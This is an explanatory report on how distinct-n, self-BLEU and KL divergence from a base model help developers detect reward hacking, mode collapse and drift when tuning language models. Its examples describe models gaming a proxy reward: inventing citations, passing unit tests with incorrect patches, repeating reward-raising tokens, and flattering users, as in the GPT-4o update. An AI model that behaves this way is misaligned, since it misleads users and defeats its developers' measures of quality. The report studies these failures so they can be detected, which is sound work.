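# Distinct-n, self-BLEU and KL divergence from the base model as guards against reward hacking in language model tuning

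## What can go wrong when a language model is tuned for reward?

Developers use distinct-n, self-BLEU and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to track how a language model's outputs change while they tune it to earn a reward. Distinct-n measures repetition as the share of n-word sequences in a text, or in a batch of texts, that are different from one another. Self-BLEU measures how much of each output's wording recurs in the model's other outputs. KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Developers can compute all three without asking people to judge whether the outputs are any good, which makes the measurements inexpensive but, at best, indirect signs of trouble.

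### Language models and sampling

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It builds up the probability of a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on tuning language models with rewards, writes the probability of a text of $T$ tokens as a product:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, a program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can give different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the program draws them at those rates at temperature 1, and at roughly 0.78,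 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. Near zero, it almost always draws the top candidate. Temperature therefore changes how varied the outputs are without changing the model, so comparing variety before and after tuning means little unless both sets of outputs were generated at the same temperature.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, the system being trained is called the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is the distribution over outputs that the model gives for each prompt. In this report, the *base model* is the frozen model that tuning starts from and that developers compare the policy with. Lambert's RLHF Book instead uses "base model" only for a model fresh from pretraining on large amounts of web text, and calls the model used for comparison the "reference model". The two are the same only when tuning starts directly from a pretrained model.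 According to the book, the reference model is more often one that has already had instruction tuning (training on example questions and answers), and is sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

The measured distance from a starting model depends on which model that is. The book prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through instruction tuning and reward tuning, answers in two sentences. A policy that starts from a pretrained model still has to learn that change of format, and all of it will count as distance.

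### One round of reward tuning

In each round of reward tuning, the program draws several outputs from the model for a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this many thousands of times with new prompts and the updated model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Four outputs with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 get adjustments of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the model gives the same answer all four times, the scores are also identical, so the method has nothing to compare and the formula divides by zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

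The scores come from either a second network or a program that checks the output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. It then scores every output during tuning without human input. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that the Tülu 3 team introduced in 2024, a program might compare a final number with the known solution or run unit tests on code. In *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject, Lambert describes RLVR as the same loop as RLHF with a different source of reward.

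Either way, training raises the average score that the policy $\pi$ earns over prompts $x$ and outputs $y$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

The formula treats the score $r$ as accurate. It also doesn't reward variety. If ten different answers each score 1, a policy that gives all ten equally often and a policy that always gives the same one both average 1.

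### Reward hacking, mode collapse and drift

The qualities developers want from a model, such as helpfulness or working code, are too complicated to compute, so tuning uses a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for them. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition, which is narrower and requires that performance under the true reward gets worse. It calls a proxy unhackable if a rise in the expected proxy reward can never come with a fall in the expected true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, the paper proves, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant and so ranks no policy above another. But a tuning run starts from a decent model and visits only a few of those policies. Whether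 it reaches bad ones depends on how far and how hard it searches.

Tuning for reward fairly often goes wrong in RLHF. The usual pattern, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, is that the training reward keeps climbing while the quality of the outputs peaks and then declines. The model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task.

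In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they told it, then withdrew the update within days. The update included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote afterwards that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update's offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users.

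Checking answers with a program narrows the gap between proxy and goal but doesn't close it. As *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, passing a set of public unit tests is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct, so a fail is much more trustworthy than a pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes attacks that searched for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference solution. The attacks found such patches for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, all collections of programming or command-line tasks. Each attack had only one attempt, so the true shares may well be higher. However, a policy won't necessarily find an existing exploit during training, and Lambert considers verifiable rewards much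 less prone to this kind of failure than reward models.

A model can hack its reward without producing less varied outputs. Suppose a reward model gives extra points to answers that cite research, and after tuning, the policy backs every answer with an invented study. Each study has its own authors, year and journal, and suits the question. A thousand outputs would contain a thousand different citations, with little repetition or overlap, but the answers would be worse than before tuning.

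*Mode collapse* occurs when the policy concentrates on a few of the acceptable outputs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a focus on a small set of high-reward responses at the expense of equally valid alternatives. Suppose people ask a model to name a new bakery. Before tuning, a hundred draws gave sixty different names, most of them usable. After tuning, ninety-five of a hundred draws give "The Daily Loaf". Raters like that name and it deserves its score, so this isn't hacking, but a user who wants ten suggestions mostly gets the same name, as do other users. Checking outputs one at a time won't catch this, because each is acceptable on its own. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about training runs in which the reward improves and each answer scores well while the range of answers shrinks.

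Such losses seem to be common. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found more uniform outputs after tuning in summarisation, reasoning and open-ended writing. In its own comparison of 13 models on 15 tasks, the same tuning method affected variety differently depending on the training data, so reward is not the only possible cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse more to the objective itself, arguing that it follows naturally from maximising expected reward and therefore persists even in carefully tuned runs. This is plausible because the formula above neither rewards nor penalises variety, but that only permits collapse, and something in the updates must still push the policy towards it.

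*Drift* is any change in the policy's output distribution away from that of the base model. Some drift is desirable, since the purpose of tuning is to change the model's outputs. For example, if a base model answers "What is 17 times 24?" correctly in one draw out of twenty and the tuned policy does so in nineteen out of twenty, the distribution has changed a lot, and all of that change is an improvement. Lambert plots a real run of this kind, in which the pretrained model OLMo-2-7B was trained directly with a verifiable reward. Over about a million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one output, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

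Reward hacking, loss of diversity and drift from the base model can occur together. Lambert lists the word "Javascript" repeated over and over among the typical outputs of over-optimised models. The RLHF Book explains that some rare tokens happen to raise a reward model's score through quirks of its training, and repeating them raises it further. Such text is hacked, collapsed and very far from anything the base model would write, so any of the three measurements would detect it. Cases like this probably explain why practical advice tends to treat the three failures as one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for instance, describes low diversity as consistent but repetitive, "reward-hacked responses", and treats a fast-growing KL divergence as a frequent sign of movement towards a narrow mode. The earlier examples show how misleading this can be. The answers in the bakery name example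 were good, the invented studies were varied, and the multiplication example had a large KL divergence even though nothing was wrong.

### Gauges and penalties

Developers can use a measurement as a *gauge* or a *penalty*. With a gauge, people watch the measurement and may stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint or change a setting, but the measurement has no direct effect on the weights. With a penalty, the program subtracts the measurement from the reward, so it affects every update even if nobody is monitoring it.

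KL divergence can be used both to monitor training and as a penalty. Lambert reports that practitioners watch the KL curve during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Most RLHF runs also multiply the divergence by a coefficient, beta, and subtract the result from the reward. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the base model. In the OLMo run above, beta was set to zero, so the developers logged the divergence but did not penalize it.

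A KL penalty works without anyone monitoring it, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, that KL divergence adds up every deviation into a single number, regardless of how it changes the meaning of the output. The penalty therefore applies at the same rate to a policy that has learned to multiply and one that has learned to flatter. If a metric is only monitored, a person can read some outputs and judge whether the drift is harmful.

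Putting a measurement into the objective can also make it less reliable, because training may improve the number without improving what it was meant to track. The proxy reward is hackable for the same reason. Wang and colleagues extend this concern to measurements used to decide when to stop a run. The pressure there seems much weaker, though not absent, because a person choosing among a few dozen checkpoints searches far less thoroughly than an optimiser adjusting billions of weights.

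### Why developers want signals without labels

The obvious way to detect reward hacking is to ask people whether the outputs have improved, but a tuning run produces too many for them to read. At one minute each, reading the million or so outputs in the OLMo run, which tuned a small model, would take a person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Even Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who measured over-optimisation in 2023, used a large reward model in place of human judges because, as Lambert explains, people are too expensive to query during training.

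Developers run held-out evaluations, tests that play no part in the reward, and these remain the more direct evidence. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's record of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, which only a separate measure of accuracy could reveal. It also describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma enlarged it from 36 samples to 500. Such tests take time, are noisy when small, and cover only the faults that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, had no deployment evaluation that tracked flattery at the time of the GPT-4o update. An individual output usually has no true reward to check against, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that research on hacking has therefore had to rely on later evaluations, probes or anecdote.

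Distinct-n, self-BLEU and KL divergence can all be computed at every training step. Distinct-n and self-BLEU need only the sampled texts, which training produces anyway. KL divergence also needs the probabilities that the policy and the base model assign to those texts, which requires an extra pass through the frozen base model for each output.

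## What do Distinct-n and self-BLEU count?

Distinct-n and self-BLEU both count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. "The old lighthouse" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams (or bigrams) and one 3-gram. Both metrics ignore meaning, so they treat "the shop is shut" and "a store has closed" as having nothing in common.

### Distinct-n

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 because early neural chatbots tended to give the same safe reply to everything. When they trained a standard model on film dialogue, four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its responses. The metric is a simple ratio:

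$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 is 5/6, or 0.83. Its five bigrams are all different, so its distinct-2 is 1. A low score means a lot of repetition.

Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words for distinct-2 as well. A ten-word output has only nine bigrams, so its distinct-2 can't exceed 0.9 under their version. Later papers usually divide by the number of n-grams, as in the formula above. The difference is noticeable only for short texts.

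On 2,114 Twitter messages, their baseline model had a distinct-1 of 0.023, or about one distinct word for every 43 it generated. One of their improved models reached 0.051. An older system, which treated replying as a translation problem, scored 0.098, yet human judges preferred the replies of the model that scored 0.051. A higher Distinct-n doesn't mean a better model, because an odd or wrong word raises the score as much as a well-chosen one.

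Developers can compute the ratio for each output separately and average the results, or pool all the outputs and compute it once, as Li and colleagues did. The per-output version measures only repetition within a text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) uses the name seq-rep-n for one minus the Distinct-n of a single text. The pooled version also counts a phrase as repeated when it occurs once in each of several outputs, so it mixes variety within outputs with variety across them.

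### How BLEU compares a text with references

Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a machine translation score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in *BLEU* (2002) as a cheap substitute for human judges. A program compares a candidate translation with one or more human reference translations and gives a higher score to a candidate that shares more n-grams with them.

The program first computes the *precision* for single words, the share of the candidate's words that occur in a reference. A bad candidate can easily get a high score on this measure. Papineni and colleagues give the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. To fix this, they *clip* the count, so that each word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that contains it most often. "The" occurs twice in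 the reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

The program repeats this for sequences of two, three and four words, then combines the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root (the geometric mean). Precisions of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, give 0.33. If any precision is zero, the result is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they first added up the counts over a whole test set. But self-BLEU scores each output separately, and a short output often shares no four-word sequence with any other. Many programs therefore replace the zero with a small positive number, called smoothing, and the choice of number affects the score.

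Very short candidates are a further problem. The candidate "of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains those two words in that order. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty*, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for sequences of n words, $c$ is the length of the candidate, and $r$ is the reference length closest to $c$. For a two-word candidate and a 16-word reference, the penalty is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.001. Candidates longer than their references need no penalty because the extra words already lower the precision.

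### From BLEU to self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a toolkit for comparing text generators, used BLEU to compare a model's outputs with one another instead of with human references. Most of the generators in the toolkit were generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce text that a second can't tell from real text. These networks are prone to mode collapse. Self-BLEU takes each output in turn as the candidate, uses all the others as references, and averages the scores. For a batch $Y$ of $k$ outputs:

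$$\text{Self-BLEU}(Y) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{BLEU}\left(y_i,\; Y \setminus \{y_i\}\right)$$

High self-BLEU means that the outputs are alike, so it runs in the opposite direction to Distinct-n.

A self-BLEU score depends heavily on the longest n-gram counted. Zhu and colleagues trained models on image captions and reported self-BLEU with maximum lengths from two to five words. One model, TextGAN, looked slightly more varied than another, SeqGAN, with a maximum of two (0.942 against 0.950), but far less varied with a maximum of five (0.746 against 0.489). Nearly all captions share pairs such as "a man" or "on a", so scores based on short sequences are all close to 1. A shared run of five words is better evidence that a model is reusing its own phrasing. Papers still differ in the maximum they choose. *SMCLM* (2025), for instance, evaluates a paraphrase generator with a maximum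 of three.

Self-BLEU also has a pairwise version, which compares each output with one other output at a time and averages over all pairs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes self-BLEU this way, while *Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (2021) calls the pairwise average p-BLEU. The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose a model produces eight copies of one sentence and eight of another that shares no words with it. Under the definition in *Texygen*, every output has an exact copy among its references, so self-BLEU is 1. In the pairwise version, each output matches seven of the other fifteen, so the score is 7/15, or about 0.47. A set of 500 different sentences that each occur twice also has a *Texygen* self-BLEU of 1, the same as a thousand copies of one sentence.

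Research on paraphrasing uses the same name for a different metric. In *ParaSCI* (2021), a dataset of paraphrases from scientific papers, Self-BLEU is the BLEU score between a sentence and its paraphrase, so a high value means that the paraphrase copies the original. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out the double use in a footnote to *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. A model that gives the same answer to every prompt would score 1 on the diversity metric but could score close to zero on the paraphrasing metric, because its answer needn't resemble any of the prompts. From here on, self-BLEU means the comparison between outputs, in the *Texygen* version unless the text says otherwise.

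### One example through both metrics

Consider two batches of four outputs, each ten words long. Batch P consists of four copies of this sentence, which repeats no word:

- The old lighthouse keeper painted his narrow wooden boat green

In batch Q, each output repeats its own two-word phrase five times, and no two outputs share a word:

- very good very good very good very good very good
- thank you thank you thank you thank you thank you
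- blue sky blue sky blue sky blue sky blue sky
- stop now stop now stop now stop now stop now

Each output in P has ten different words out of ten, for a distinct-1 of 1.0, while each output in Q has two out of ten, or 0.2. When the outputs are pooled within each batch, each batch contains forty words. P has only ten different ones, because the copies add no new words, and Q has eight.

In P, every n-gram of an output occurs in the other three, so all four precisions are 1. The outputs are equally long, so the brevity penalty is also 1, which makes self-BLEU 1. In Q, no two outputs share a word, so the precisions are 0, and self-BLEU without smoothing is also 0.

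| Measurement | Batch P: one sentence, four times | Batch Q: four different loops |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1, per output | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Distinct-2, per output | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Distinct-1, pooled | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Distinct-2, pooled | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Self-BLEU | 1 | 0 |

Batch P repeats one readable output, while the outputs in batch Q are completely different from one another but all unusable. Their pooled scores are nearly the same, so a developer who logs only pooled Distinct-n could see it fall to around 0.2 and not know which fault to look for.

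The other measurements each miss one of the faults entirely. P gets a perfect score on per-output Distinct-n, and Q gets a perfect score on self-BLEU. Using both metrics would catch either fault. Four ten-word sentences with no word repeated anywhere in the batch would score 1.0 on per-output Distinct-1 and 0 on self-BLEU. Forty different words drawn at random from a dictionary and split into four outputs would get the same scores, so good values on both metrics don't mean that the outputs make sense.

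### Longer texts have lower Distinct-n

Distinct-n tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the writer's vocabulary and habits stay the same. Each additional word adds one to the total, but it adds to the count of different words only if it hasn't occurred before, and common words such as "the" and "of" soon repeat. Linguists call distinct-1 the type-token ratio, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, lists sensitivity to length as its known weakness. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) cites research on children's speech, some of it from the 1940s, in which the ratio dropped as a child spoke more.

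*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* concludes that diversity scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. It adds up pooled Distinct-n for n from one to four, so the maximum is 4, and applies this to 500 news articles and summaries of them. The full articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.64, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and scored 3.04. The journalists and subjects were the same, so length is probably the main reason for the gap. Summaries by six language models, which averaged between 55 and 133 words, also all scored higher than the full articles. Comparing these scores without accounting for length would make the journalists seem more repetitive than any of the six models.

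This matters for reward tuning because tuning often changes how much a model writes. Ito and colleagues cite evidence that language model judges give higher ratings to longer texts. If such a judge supplies the reward, the policy is likely to learn to write more, and its Distinct-n would then fall even if it had lost no variety. Distinct-n can also miss a real loss of variety, since a policy that collapses onto the answer "Yes" has a perfect distinct-1 for every output.

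Self-BLEU depends much less on length. The same comparison of summaries found only a low correlation between self-BLEU and length. One likely reason is that BLEU's precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference texts, so a longer candidate has more n-grams that could match but also more that might not.

The simplest remedy is to cut all outputs to the same number of words before computing Distinct-n. However, this discards the later text, where a failing model often starts to loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), a study of how sampling methods affect generated text, classes an output as stuck in a loop when a phrase occurs at least three times in a row at its end. A developer who keeps only the first hundred words of each output could miss every such loop. An alternative is to compute distinct-1 in a fixed-size window that slides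 along the text, then average the results. This includes the end of the text but misses repetitions further apart than the width of the window.

### The expectation-adjusted correction

Liu and colleagues propose changing the denominator instead. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) divides the number of different tokens by the number that one would expect from random draws of the same total length. Suppose a program draws $C$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, all equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular token is $(V-1)/V$, and the chance that all $C$ draws miss it is that fraction to the power $C$. The expected number of different tokens is therefore $V$ times the chance that a token occurs at least once, and with $N$ different tokens in the real text:

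$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The denominator of distinct-1 keeps growing with every token, whereas this one rises more and more slowly as $C$ grows and levels off at $V$. It overstates how many different words real writers would use, because they don't use all words equally often. Liu and colleagues assume that it overstates the number by roughly the same factor at every length.

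Two of the dialogue models in their experiments show the effect. Both had a distinct-1 of 2.35%, but the one trained with a confidence penalty averaged 8.67 tokens per reply and the one trained with unlikelihood training averaged 9.93. Over the 5,800 test replies, the first model wrote about 50,300 tokens, roughly 1,180 of them different, and the second wrote about 57,600, roughly 1,350 of them different. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected numbers of different tokens are about 24,600 and 25,900. EAD is then 4.80% for the confidence penalty and 5.23% for unlikelihood training. Human raters also found the replies from unlikelihood training slightly more varied, at 5.35 against 5.08 on a ten-point scale.

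Across ten such models, EAD's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.62 on everyday dialogues and 0.65 on film subtitles, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for distinct-1. Ten models is a small sample, and the rating instructions probably favoured EAD. Raters were told not to count different words, because new words are harder to add in a longer sentence, and EAD is meant to remove that same bias.

The correction is also much weaker for small samples. When $C$ is far below $V$, random draws rarely repeat a token, so the expected number of different tokens is almost $C$ and EAD is almost the same as distinct-1. For one 500-token answer, the denominator is 496 instead of 500. For sixteen answers of 200 tokens each, it is 3,038 instead of 3,200, a change of about 5%. Liu and colleagues showed that EAD stays steady as sentences get longer, but they used sets of 2,000 sentences. EAD corrects very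 little when a developer compares a handful of outputs for one prompt, so matching their lengths would work better.

The choice of $V$ also affects the scores. With a vocabulary of 128,000, roughly that of Llama 3.1, and the same token counts, the two scores above would be 2.84% and 2.92%, and most of the gap between the models would disappear. Liu and colleagues write that $V$ makes little difference once it exceeds about 30,000, but their formula doesn't support this for test sets of this size. They do recommend using the same $V$ for all the models in a comparison.

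For longer n-grams, the right value of $V$ is unclear. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 930 million bigrams. If $V$ is that large, the denominator nearly equals the number of bigrams in the text, and the correction vanishes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* nevertheless averages EAD over sequences of one to five tokens, on samples of sixteen outputs per prompt. EAD also fell with length on Twitter data. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the character limit leads people to pack more into fewer words, and they advise checking how the score behaves on the training data before relying on it.

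### Larger batches have higher self-BLEU

Self-BLEU rises with the number of outputs in the batch, because each additional output is another reference that may contain a matching n-gram. Papineni and colleagues warned of this effect in translation, where the same human translator scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. A new reference can never lower a clipped precision, so it can lower the score only through the brevity penalty, if it is longer than the candidate and closer to it in length than the other references are.

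A simple model shows how large the effect can get. Suppose a policy has sixty possible ten-word outputs, all equally likely, with no word repeated within or between them. An output then scores 1 if a copy of it occurs elsewhere in the batch and 0 if not. These are the average scores for batches of different sizes:

| Outputs in the batch | Self-BLEU | Pairwise self-BLEU | Pooled distinct-1 | Pairs to compare |
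|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 240 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.017 | 0.49 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.06 | 999,000 |

The policy is the same in every row, but it looks varied with 16 outputs and completely collapsed with 1,000. Pooled distinct-1 changes just as much, because a larger batch is a longer text. Only the pairwise score stays the same, at 1/60, the chance that two outputs match, so it is better for comparing batches of different sizes. Its drawback is that the values can be tiny. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the summaries of 500 news articles scored between 0 and 0.047, depending on the model.

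A self-BLEU value thus means little without the batch size, which papers don't always report. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) computes its own scores from 1,000 sentences and notes that *Texygen* doesn't make clear how many it used.

Self-BLEU's computing time grows roughly with the square of the batch size, since each of $k$ outputs has to be compared with $k-1$ others. For about 50,000 texts, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated between 48 and 800 hours for self-BLEU and similar scores, and left them out. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* scored only 1,000 of its 5,000 outputs, each against the 4,999 others, which saves four-fifths of the comparisons without changing the number of references. During tuning, self-BLEU can be computed quickly within a group of outputs for one prompt, since a group of sixteen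 needs only 240 comparisons. Distinct-n requires a single pass through the text, so its computing time grows in proportion to the amount of text.

### Tokeniser, temperature and prompts

Both metrics depend on how the program splits text into units. If it splits the replies "I don't know." and "I don't know!" only at spaces, "know." and "know!" are different words, so two of the three words in each reply match and pooled distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. If it treats punctuation marks as separate tokens, three of the four tokens match and pooled distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.63. Splitting words into pieces produces more matches still, because "unhelpful" and "unlikely" may then share the token "un". The choice rarely matters within one tuning run, since the policy and the base model normally have the same tokeniser, but it can distort comparisons between different families of models.

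Temperature also affects both scores. In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, two draws match 46% of the time at temperature 1 and 65% at temperature 0.5. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, temperatures below 0.9 sharply increased the share of outputs stuck in loops. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled all its models at 0.6 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended setting for its base model is 1.0.

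The choice of prompts can hide a collapse. Suppose a policy gives only one answer to each prompt, however many times it is sampled. Sixteen answers to a single prompt would have a self-BLEU of 1, but one answer to each of 500 different prompts would probably have a low self-BLEU, because the answers are about different things. Sampling across prompts can still reveal a different fault, such as a policy that starts every answer with the same paragraph of praise for the question. In sixteen answers to one prompt, that paragraph is hard to distinguish from wording that the prompt calls for.

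Even with the sampling method fixed, scores from different sets of prompts aren't comparable. Li and colleagues' baseline models had a distinct-1 of 0.023 on Twitter messages and 0.0056 on film dialogue, a fourfold difference between two models of the same design. Comparing checkpoints in a tuning run therefore requires using the same prompts, temperature, number of outputs and tokeniser for each one.

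## What does KL divergence from the base model measure, and how is it estimated?

Kullback and Leibler introduced KL divergence in 1951. For one prompt $x$, it is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two models give to an output $y$, taken over outputs drawn from the first model. With $\pi$ for the policy and $b$ for the base model:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)}$$

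The result is zero if both models give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Since an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the log-ratio for an output of $T$ tokens is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

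### Nats per token and nats per output

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. An output with a log-ratio of 1 nat is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the base model, and one with a log-ratio of 2.3 nats is about ten times as likely. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Some practitioners log the KL for a whole output, and others divide it by the number of tokens. The two figures can differ by a factor of hundreds. A policy that averages 0.02 nats per token over 500-token answers has a KL of 10 nats per output. If its answers grow to 1,000 tokens at the same rate per token, the per-output KL doubles to 20 nats.

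The choice between per-token and whole-output KL can also affect which method looks better. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) steer a frozen model with a method that limits KL at each token, but they compare it with other methods on whole-output KL. They acknowledge that this favours the other methods, some of which optimise whole-output KL directly. They also keep to values below 10 nats, because policies beyond that point show significant signs of overfitting to the reward. That limit applies to whole outputs and would be meaningless per token.

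### The direction matters

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL of the policy from the base model is:

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two models gives a different number:

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

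Reward tuning normally uses the *reverse* KL, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b)$. It weights each log-ratio by the policy's own probability, so it penalizes the policy for often producing outputs that the base model would rarely produce. Outputs that the policy has stopped producing have zero weight. The *forward* KL, $\text{KL}(b \,\|\, \pi)$, uses the base model's probabilities as weights, so it penalizes the policy for no longer producing outputs that the base model produces.

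If the policy in the example moves to (0.99, 0.01), the reverse KL rises to 0.64 nats and the forward KL to 1.61. As B's probability approaches zero, the reverse KL levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the forward KL grows without limit. The reverse KL penalty for giving up one of two equally good answers is therefore modest. A forward KL penalty wouldn't necessarily keep outputs varied, however. Research cited in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the base model's probabilities.

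### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the KL of a real language model exactly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible outputs of just ten tokens. Developers instead draw outputs from the policy and average a quantity computed from each one. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such quantities, which he named k1, k2 and k3. All three use the ratio $r = b(y \mid x) / \pi(y \mid x)$, with the base model's probability on top:

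$$k_1 = -\ln r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\ln r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \ln r$$

For the two-output example, $r$ is 0.56 for A and 5 for B, which gives these values:

| Estimator | Value if A is drawn (90%) | Value if B is drawn (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

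The k1 estimator is the log-ratio from the definition, so its expected value is the KL divergence. A single sample is negative when the policy draws an output to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the policy does, such as B, but these outputs are too rare under the policy to make the KL itself negative.

Negative samples cause more trouble when the two models are close. Schulman compared two normal distributions whose means were one-tenth of a standard deviation apart, which gives a true KL of 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value. An average of 100 samples would still be negative about three times in ten, so a negative KL early in a training log isn't necessarily a bug.

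The k2 estimator is never negative and varies less, but it is *biased*, meaning its average differs from the true value. The bias was only 0.2% of the true value for the close curves, but 25% for curves a full standard deviation apart. In the two-output example, k2 is 23% too low.

The k3 estimator adds $r - 1$ to k1. The average of $r - 1$ over the policy's outputs is zero because both models' probabilities sum to one, so adding it leaves the average estimate unchanged. In the example, $r - 1$ is −0.44 for A and 4 for B, and 0.9 × (−0.44) + 0.1 × 4 ≈ 0. Adding $r - 1$ also makes the estimate from every sample zero or positive, since $\ln r$ never exceeds $r - 1$. For the close curves, the standard deviation of k3 was 1.42 times the true KL, compared with 20 times for k1.

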